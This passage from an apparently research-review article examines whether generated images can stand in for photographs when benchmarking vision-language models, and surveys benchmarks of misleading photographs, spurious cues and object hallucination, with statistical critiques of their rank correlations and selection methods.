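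GPT-4, GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro scored far above the others, and Wang and colleagues tested them only on pictures without people. Without those three, r falls to about 0.92, which is still high, but some of the remaining models have large gaps between their scores on generated images and photographs. BEiT-3 scored 41.2% on generated images and 26.3% on photographs, so relying on the generated images would overestimate its accuracy on photographs by more than half. BEiT-3's figures need some caution, because its published scores by question type average about 25%, which doesn't fit its overall score of 35.9%. BLIP2 12B has no such discrepancy, and it also has a large gap, with 24.8% on generated images and 14.3% on photographs.

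A high Pearson's r doesn't guarantee that the models are in the right order either. *Benchmarking Face Recognition without Real Faces* (Borsukiewicz, Lunghi and colleagues, 2026) compared 12 sets of artificial faces with 7 sets of photographs, using 24 face-recognition models. These are not vision-language models, but the same statistics apply. One measure was the equal error rate, which is a system's error rate when it accepts strangers as often as it rejects the right person. On that measure, the artificial set SynMulti-PIE had an average r of 0.85 with the photographs. Its average rank correlation, which uses only the order of the models, was −0.10. A likely reason is that a few weak models did much worse than the rest on every set, which is enough to produce a high r, while the order of the many good models was close to random.

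Borsukiewicz and colleagues also measured how well the sets of photographs agreed with one another, a baseline that the studies of vision-language models lack. Two artificial sets, MorphFace and Vec2Face, agreed with the photographs about as well as the photographs agreed among themselves, which is as much as one could reasonably expect. A third set, CemiFace, was closer to real faces than either of them by a common statistical measure but was worse for ranking the models, so looking realistic wasn't enough.

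### Ranking, error rate and individual failures

Calling generated images a good substitute for photographs can mean that they rank models in the same order, that they give the same error rates, or that models fail on the same items. If every model failed on the same items with both kinds of picture, the error rates and ranking would also match, but models can have the same ranking with different error rates, or the same error rates with failures on different items. The evidence is strongest for matching rankings, weaker for matching error rates, and weakest for failures on the same items.

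There is fairly good evidence that models rank similarly on generated images and photographs. The order of the seven models in Mushkani's study was the same on both, as was the order of the three in BLEnD-Vis, even with the older generator. For the 13 open models in HaloQuest, the rank correlation between the two is about 0.95. But models with similar scores can change places. Wang and colleagues also trained four models on HaloQuest's examples. On generated images, the trained BLIP2 beat the trained MiniGPT-4 13B by 36.6% to 33.3%, but on photographs MiniGPT-4 won by 39.7% to 29.0%. A developer choosing between them by their results on generated images would have picked the one that does much worse on photographs.

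A rank correlation can be statistically convincing and still leave room for a lot of movement. It comes from the formula

ρ = 1 − 6 × Σd² / (n × (n² − 1))

where n is the number of models and d is the number of places by which a model's two ranks differ. Perrault, Takiar and colleagues (2026), in *RealityBench*, compared rendered scenes with real photographs of the sort that workers take to document a job, such as a tape measure held against an object. They tested 22 models on three matched questions and found that ρ was at least 0.63 for each. They conclude that rankings transfer, and chance is indeed an unlikely explanation. Yet with 22 models, a ρ of 0.63 means that the typical model moves by five or six places. That is good enough to tell strong models from weak ones, but not to choose among the top five.

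There is much less evidence that models have similar error rates on generated images and photographs. In BLEnD-Vis, every model's score with the newer generator was within two points of its score with photographs, in a test of 100 facts. The gaps in other comparisons were often larger, and they varied from model to model, so no single correction would remove them. In the study by Gao and colleagues, Qwen-VL lost 7.7 points on POPE and mPLUG-Owl lost 1.3. A published error rate on generated images is therefore a poor estimate of how often a given model will fail with photographs.

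Establishing whether models fail on the same items is harder, because it requires matched pairs and a record of each answer. Error totals are almost no help. LLaVA-1.5 made 300 errors on the 3,000 random-version POPE questions with photographs and 469 with generated images. The 469 could include all 300 of the original errors or none of them. If the two sets of errors were unrelated, about 47 questions would be in both. This is a practical concern, since generative models failed about equally often on SCAM's photographs of handwritten notes and on their digital copies, but largely on different pictures.

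*BYO-Eval* (2025) made real copies of computer-generated chess scenes and had models count the pieces, from one to eight, in both versions. It correlated the models' predictions picture by picture and found close agreement for most models. However, the number of pieces varies from picture to picture, so any model that can roughly count will give higher answers for fuller boards in both versions. Its predictions would correlate strongly even if it miscounted different boards in each version. Testing whether the same boards cause trouble would require correlating the errors instead.

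Item-level agreement matters most when developers use a benchmark to find out what is wrong with a model. If Qwen-VL fails on a generated image of an emu but succeeds on a photograph of one, developers who study the failure may fix the wrong problem. Two different photographs of an emu might also give different results, so a fair test would include a second photograph for every item. The share of failures that recur between the two photographs would be the baseline for the share that recur between a photograph and a generated image.

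## Tests built from photographs that mislead models

An ordinary photograph can mislead a model unintentionally. A mirror may make a room with one lamp seem to have two, and a row of stools may look like mushrooms. If models fail on such photographs for the same reasons they fail on pictures made to mislead them, results on the purpose-made pictures are more informative about ordinary use.

### Photographs that look like something else

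Chen, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *MVI-Bench*, sort misleading images into six categories at three levels.

| Level | Category | What misleads the model |
|---|---|---|
| Concept | Visual resemblance | One object looks like another, as stools look like mushrooms |
| Concept | Representation confusion | A photograph or painting of an object looks like the object itself |
| Attribute | Material confusion | One material or texture looks like another |
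| Relationship | Mirror reflection | A reflection looks like a real object |
| Relationship | Occlusion confusion | Something hides part of an object |
| Relationship | Visual illusion | Layout, lighting or perspective deceives |

The benchmark has 624 misleading images, each paired with a normal image that shows nearly the same scene without the misleading cue. Each model answers the same four-option question about both images. A model's sensitivity is the share of its accuracy on the normal images that it loses on the misleading ones, calculated the same way as Han and colleagues' declined ratio for CorrelationQA. Some results for the 18 models follow.

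| Model | Accuracy on misleading images | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 Chat | 63.8% | 23.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 62.8% | 20.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 62.5% | 22.0% |
| Qwen2-VL-72B | 58.2% | 31.5% |
| GPT-4o | 53.4% | 27.3% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 42.1% | 42.1% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 41.5% | 45.0% |
| Molmo-7B | 37.7% | 48.7% |
| People | 98.2% | 1.6% |

(Gemini 2.5 Pro's scores by category imply a sensitivity of about 26%, so the published 22.0% may be a mistake.)

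The smaller models had the most trouble with mirrors. LLaVA-OneVision-7B fell from 88.5% on normal images to 23.1% on images with reflections, about what it would score by guessing among four options. Illusions were hard for models of every size. InternVL3 scored between 48% and 52% on them whether it had 2 or 78 billion parameters.

These scores exaggerate how often misleading photographs mislead models, because Chen and colleagues removed many of the easier pairs. They tested the candidates on two small models, InternVL3-2B and Qwen2.5-VL-3B, and dropped many of the pairs that both models answered entirely correctly. This removed 165 pairs, reducing the test from 1,578 questions to 1,248. With those pairs restored, Qwen2.5-VL-3B would have scored about 54% on the misleading images instead of 41.5%, and its sensitivity would have been about 33% instead of 45%.

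About 81% of the misleading images in MVI-Bench are photographs from social media, and the image generator Seedream made the rest. Of the normal images paired with them, 76% were made by editing out the misleading cue. Most comparisons are therefore between an untouched photograph and an edited control. If the editing also simplified the scene, it would raise accuracy on the normal images and make the models look more sensitive to misleading cues than they are.

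### The same picture with a worse question

Ji, Fang and colleagues (2025), in *The Mirage of Multimodality*, keep the picture fixed and change the question. Their benchmark, TruthfulVQA, has 5,000 images. People picked 4,500 of them from the web for being misleading or factually wrong, and image generators made the other 500. Fifty annotators worked on the set, and at least five reviewed each item.

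Every image has questions at three levels. Level 1 questions are about something plain, such as how many people are in the picture. Level 2 questions contain a deceptive suggestion, as in one about how far the sun is from a person's foot. Level 3 questions follow a false argument. In one item, the claim that horses have evolved the intelligence of a five-year-old child comes before a question about whether they can now play the accordion sitting down.

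Across more than 50 models, mean accuracy was 81.9% at Level 1, 55.4% at Level 2 and 45.0% at Level 3. The picture is the same at each level, so the drops must come from the questions. Some of the decline may be ordinary difficulty, since the three questions ask about different things. Models answered about four in five of the plain Level 1 questions correctly, even though the pictures are deceptive. TruthfulVQA doesn't pair its deceptive pictures with normal ones, so it can't measure how much the pictures alone lower accuracy. Its low overall scores are better evidence about misleading text than about misleading photographs.

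### Whether longer reasoning helps

Ji and colleagues' main finding is that models trained to reason at length did worse on TruthfulVQA than chat models from the same company. They attribute this to what they call depth-first thinking, in which a model commits to its first interpretation of the picture and elaborates on it without considering others.

MVI-Bench partly confirms the result. QVQ-72B, an open reasoning model, scored 51.8% on the misleading images, against 58.2% for Qwen2-VL-72B, the chat model that Chen and colleagues treat as its counterpart. But the commercial models scored higher on average with reasoning. Gemini 2.5 Flash rose from 52.1% to 63.1% with thinking switched on, and GPT-5's reasoning version scored 64.4%, against 63.8% for the chat version. On mirrors, Gemini 2.5 Flash's score rose by 27 points with reasoning, while GPT-5's fell by more than 12.

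So the finding seems to apply to some early open reasoning models, not to reasoning in general. Ji and colleagues tested only models from May 2025 or earlier.

*Seeing is Believing* (Ma, Zhuang and colleagues, 2026) introduces ViSiP-Bench, a benchmark of 4,500 items showing scenes that are rare but possible, such as a boy writing 110 as the answer to a sum that comes to 114. A model first answers a multiple-choice question without the image. If its answer is wrong for the image, the researchers add the image and measure how often the model repeats the wrong answer. Telling Qwen3-VL-8B to reason step by step raised this rate from 42.7% to 47.7%. However, this result comes from prompting a fairly small model, and the researchers did not run the same comparison on commercial models.

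GPT-5.5 repeated its wrong answer on 26.0% of the items, Gemini 3 Flash on 28.6% and Claude Sonnet 4.6 on 30.4%. These are among the newest models in any study of this kind. Scale helps but, as Ma and colleagues say, doesn't solve the problem. In the Qwen2.5-VL family, the rate fell from 63.2% at 3 billion parameters to 37.0% at 72 billion.

### Starting from mistakes that models really made

Collecting deceptive photographs requires someone to guess what will deceive a model. In *Escaping the SpuriVerse*, Yang, Lee and colleagues (2025) instead start with a model's mistakes and look for their causes. They gave GPT-4o 55,911 multiple-choice questions from existing benchmarks, and it got 11,225 wrong. They were looking for errors caused by spurious correlations, where the model relies on a feature that often accompanies an answer but doesn't make it true. GPT-4o reviewed its own errors and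 attributed 1,717 to such features. Human reviewers agreed in 194 of those cases.

In one example, a person holds an umbrella and the model concludes that it is raining, although the sun is out. To test whether the umbrella causes the error, GPT-4o writes two descriptions of a sunny scene, one with an umbrella and one without, and Stable Diffusion generates ten images of each. If the umbrella is the cause, models should do worse on the images that include it. Yang and colleagues kept the 124 cases in which the suspected feature lowered accuracy by at least 30 points in at least one of three models.

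The threshold is rather lenient, because 30 points is three pictures out of ten. If the umbrella had no effect and each of the three models had an even chance of getting any picture right, at least one model would still meet the threshold about 35% of the time. In fact, 64% of the candidates met it, so luck is a poor explanation for the set as a whole, but a few of the 124 may be false alarms.

The researchers then scored 15 models on the 124 original photographs, on the generated pictures that contain the misleading feature, and on ordinary questions from the same benchmarks.

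| Model | Original photographs | Generated, with the feature | Ordinary questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 35.0% | 41.6% | 77.9% |
| o4-mini | 33.9% | 50.5% | 83.7% |
| o3 | 31.9% | 50.3% | 85.1% |
| LLaVA-1.5 | 28.7% | 28.2% | 68.4% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 25.7% | 41.2% | 76.7% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 25.3% | 35.3% | 81.9% |
| GPT-4o | 17.3% | 47.2% | 82.2% |
| Random guessing | 40.7% | 40.7% | 40.7% |

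Every model did worse than guessing on the photographs, including models that were not used to select them, such as Claude 3.7 Sonnet and LLaVA-1.5, so the features that mislead GPT-4o often mislead other companies' models too. GPT-4o would have scored zero if it had repeated its original answers, but it got 17.3% right when asked again, so some of its original errors were partly due to chance.

Thirteen of the 15 models did better on the generated pictures than on the photographs. Yang and colleagues think this is because the generated scenes are simpler. The gap could also come from how the images were selected. GPT-4o failed on every photograph, while the generated pictures only had to lower the accuracy of one of the three models by 30 points.

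Across models, the correlation between scores on the generated images and scores on the photographs is only 0.31, or 0.58 without GPT-4o, which bears on whether purpose-made failures resemble natural ones. In HaloQuest, whose models were much less evenly matched, the correlation was 0.97. A score on 124 photographs can easily be off by several points, which weakens any correlation, but these generated images would still be a poor way to choose a model for the photographs.

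Yang and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B on generated pictures showing some features and tested it on photographs showing others. Its accuracy on the photographs rose from 35.2% to 78.4%. Training on the much smaller set of real photographs raised it only to 45.6%. They conclude that the model learned to use the whole scene. But the tempting answer is wrong in every item of this kind, so a model could also improve by learning to reject its first choice. The trained model's accuracy on ordinary questions fell from 81.2% to 67.2%, as one would expect if it had learned to do this.

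Yang and colleagues acknowledge that starting from GPT-4o's errors may favour the features that mislead GPT-4o, and that two members of their own team did the human review. The 124 confirmed cases are about 1% of GPT-4o's mistakes, but the benchmark can't be used to estimate how common such errors are, because the researchers discarded any case they couldn't clearly attribute to a feature.

### Cues in photographs that nobody altered

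Hosseini, Nawathe and colleagues (2025), in *SpurLens*, find misleading features in existing photographs without generating new images. For a target object such as a bird, GPT-4 lists things that often appear with it, such as a feeder. An object detector then ranks photographs by how clearly they contain a feeder, and the model being tested has to say whether the highest- and lowest-ranked photographs contain a bird. If none of the photographs contain birds, extra "yes" answers for the highest-ranked ones are hallucinations. If they all contain birds, extra "no" answers for the lowest-ranked ones show that the model was relying on the feeder to recognise the bird.

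On COCO photographs, the results for the strongest feature of each object, averaged over objects, were as follows.

| Model | Absent object reported, with the feature | Absent object reported, without it | Present object found, with the feature | Present object found, without it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 6.8% | 0.3% | 96.9% | 86.4% |
| GPT-4o mini | 11.2% | 1.4% | 88.0% | 67.6% |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 13.5% | 1.8% | 95.3% | 80.1% |
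| Llama-3.2-11B | 18.1% | 3.8% | 95.0% | 80.0% |
| LLaVA-1.6-7B | 21.8% | 2.7% | 95.6% | 79.6% |

Qwen3.5-9B, the newest model, reported absent objects least often here but most often on photographs from ImageNet, another large collection. Its rate on ImageNet was 18.8% with the feature and 1.9% without it.

These are unedited photographs, so bad drawing or careless editing can't explain the errors. The size of the gaps needs more caution, because GPT-4 proposes up to 32 features for each object and the published figure describes the one with the largest gap, not a typical one. Hosseini and colleagues compared their gaps with a random baseline and found more than chance would produce, but they warn against using the results to rank models.

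Hosseini and colleagues also removed objects by deleting the parts of the model's input that showed them. Qwen2-VL then reported the missing object in 35.3% of COCO images with the misleading feature and 15.1% of those without it, compared with 13.5% and 1.8% for photographs that had never contained the object. The feature raised the error rate in both cases, but the rates were far higher after the deletion. They suggest that this is because images with pieces missing are unlike anything in the models' training. Another possible reason is that the rest of the photograph still contains evidence of the deleted object, such as the stance of a person riding a skateboard.

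### Swapping one object for another

A ranking of photographs can't fully isolate the feeder's effect, because photographs with feeders also tend to show gardens. *Causal-HalBench* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) changes one object and keeps the rest of the scene. In one COCO photograph, a skier becomes a bear on skis. Google's Gemini picks a replacement that rarely appears with the other objects, and an image model paints it in. The benchmark has 1,387 altered images made from 757 photographs, with 9,709 questions in all.

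For the skier, the questions are whether the image contains skis (yes), a bear (yes) and a snowboard (no). If a model infers skis or a snowboard from the presence of a person, it should report that object less often once a bear replaces the person. Xu and colleagues measure the change in how often the model correctly reports skis and how often it wrongly reports a snowboard, along with how often it misses the bear.

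| Model | Fall in finding the skis (points) | Rise in rejecting the snowboard (points) | Bear missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 8.1 | 0.3 | 21.4% |
| Kimi-VL-A3B | 5.4 | 10.2 | 7.4% |
| GPT-4o | 3.6 | 1.5 | 12.4% |
| InternVL2.5-8B | 2.8 | 7.1 | 29.3% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 1.8 | 0.5 | 27.3% |

(The column headings use the example to stand for all items of the same type.)

The scores of all nine models in the study moved in the predicted direction on the skis and the snowboard, but mostly by a few points. An edit that made the picture harder to read could have the same effects, because a model that answers "no" more often will both miss more skis and reject more snowboards. Qwen-VL did answer "no" more often on the generated copies of photographs in the study by Gao and colleagues. Xu and colleagues discarded poor images by hand and checked that the new object was recognisable, but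 that check doesn't establish that the skis were still intact after the edit. Replacing the skier with a different skier would have been a useful control.

The figures for the missed bear are even weaker evidence. Six of the nine models missed the out-of-place object less often than they missed ordinary objects in the untouched photographs. Qwen2.5-VL-7B, for example, missed the out-of-place object 27.3% of the time and ordinary objects 30.0% of the time. InternVL2.5-8B is the clearest exception, with miss rates of 29.3% for the out-of-place object and 11.1% for ordinary ones.

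Mohammad and Younis (2026), in *Shift-Reliance Alignment*, add a control that Causal-HalBench lacks. They erase an object from a photograph and leave the objects that usually appear with it. They measure a model's reliance on context as the rate at which it reports the erased object, minus the rate at which it reports an unrelated absent object in the same edited image. Damage from the editing should affect both rates, so most of its effect cancels out.

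They then tested whether reliance measured on 100 edited photographs predicts failures on other images. Across 18 open models, reliance on context predicted which ones would report absent objects in unedited COCO photographs, even after allowing for a general tendency to say yes. They measured reliance on text similarly, by pasting words onto images, and used it to predict errors on SCAM's photographs of handwritten notes. The rank correlation was 0.93 on nine models that had not been used to design the measure. This is the best evidence so far that a controlled artificial test can predict which models will fail on unaltered material.

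### Which failures appear in both kinds of material

In both untouched and edited photographs, the best-documented failure is reporting an object because the things that usually appear with it are present. This failure occurs in SpurLens's untouched photographs, in Causal-HalBench's edited ones, and in Mohammad and Younis's predictions from one kind to the other. The evidence that models fail to recognise objects in unfamiliar surroundings is strong for untouched photographs but weaker for edited ones, because the models missed only a few more bears in those.

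Models also follow written words in both real ink and digital print, although the photographs of handwritten notes were staged. In a related test on drawn shapes and photographs, *Beyond What They Say* (2026) put misleading marks on an image and then added a false hint in the text. The hint increased errors in all four models on COCO photographs, and the pattern on drawn polygons was similar but not identical. The models' explanations were a poor guide to what had misled them. Qwen2.5-VL made 49 errors on polygons with both cues, and its explanations acknowledged the marks in the image in only eight of those cases.

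A model that resists one of these cues may still be misled by another. Mohammad and Younis found a rank correlation of −0.34 between reliance on text and reliance on context, with a 95% interval from −0.76 to 0.20. A good score on rendered-text images is therefore no reason to expect a good score on misleading scenes.

ViSiP-Bench suggests that models also answer from stored knowledge rather than from the image when a scene is rare but real, as they do with images of five-legged dogs. The benchmark uses generated images where the researchers could not find photographs, and its main results combine both kinds, so the evidence from photographs alone is less clear.

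In CorrelationQA, the question can be answered from its text, and the model goes wrong by taking its answer from the picture. In MVI-Bench, SpuriVerse and SpurLens, the model has to use the picture and goes wrong by misreading it. The failure that CorrelationQA measures has so far appeared only in constructed tests. Han and colleagues used real pictures from a search engine in one experiment, but they chose which picture to attach to each question. A natural example would be a user attaching the wrong photograph to a question that makes sense without one.

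### How often such pictures occur in use

None of these studies scored the same models on both images depicting false answers and images that people had uploaded to a chatbot. The deceptive photographs in MVI-Bench and TruthfulVQA come from the web, but people selected them for being deceptive, so they are no more typical of uploads than generated images are.

The formula that Mohammad and Younis use to choose between models shows why this matters. For a single cue, it is

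expected error = ordinary error + reliance × share of questions on which the cue misleads

A model with an ordinary error rate of 5% and a reliance of 40 points would get 25% of questions wrong if the cue misled on half of them, as in many purpose-built tests. Mohammad and Younis estimate that misleading context affects about 2% of questions about random objects in uncurated photographs, and about 7% of the questions that people wrote about COCO objects for the VQAv2 benchmark. At those rates, the same model would get 5.8% or 7.8% wrong.

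Tests with purpose-made pictures can estimate the reliance term, at least roughly. The share has to be measured from real uploads, and none of these studies has measured it for pictures that show a wrong answer to the accompanying question.
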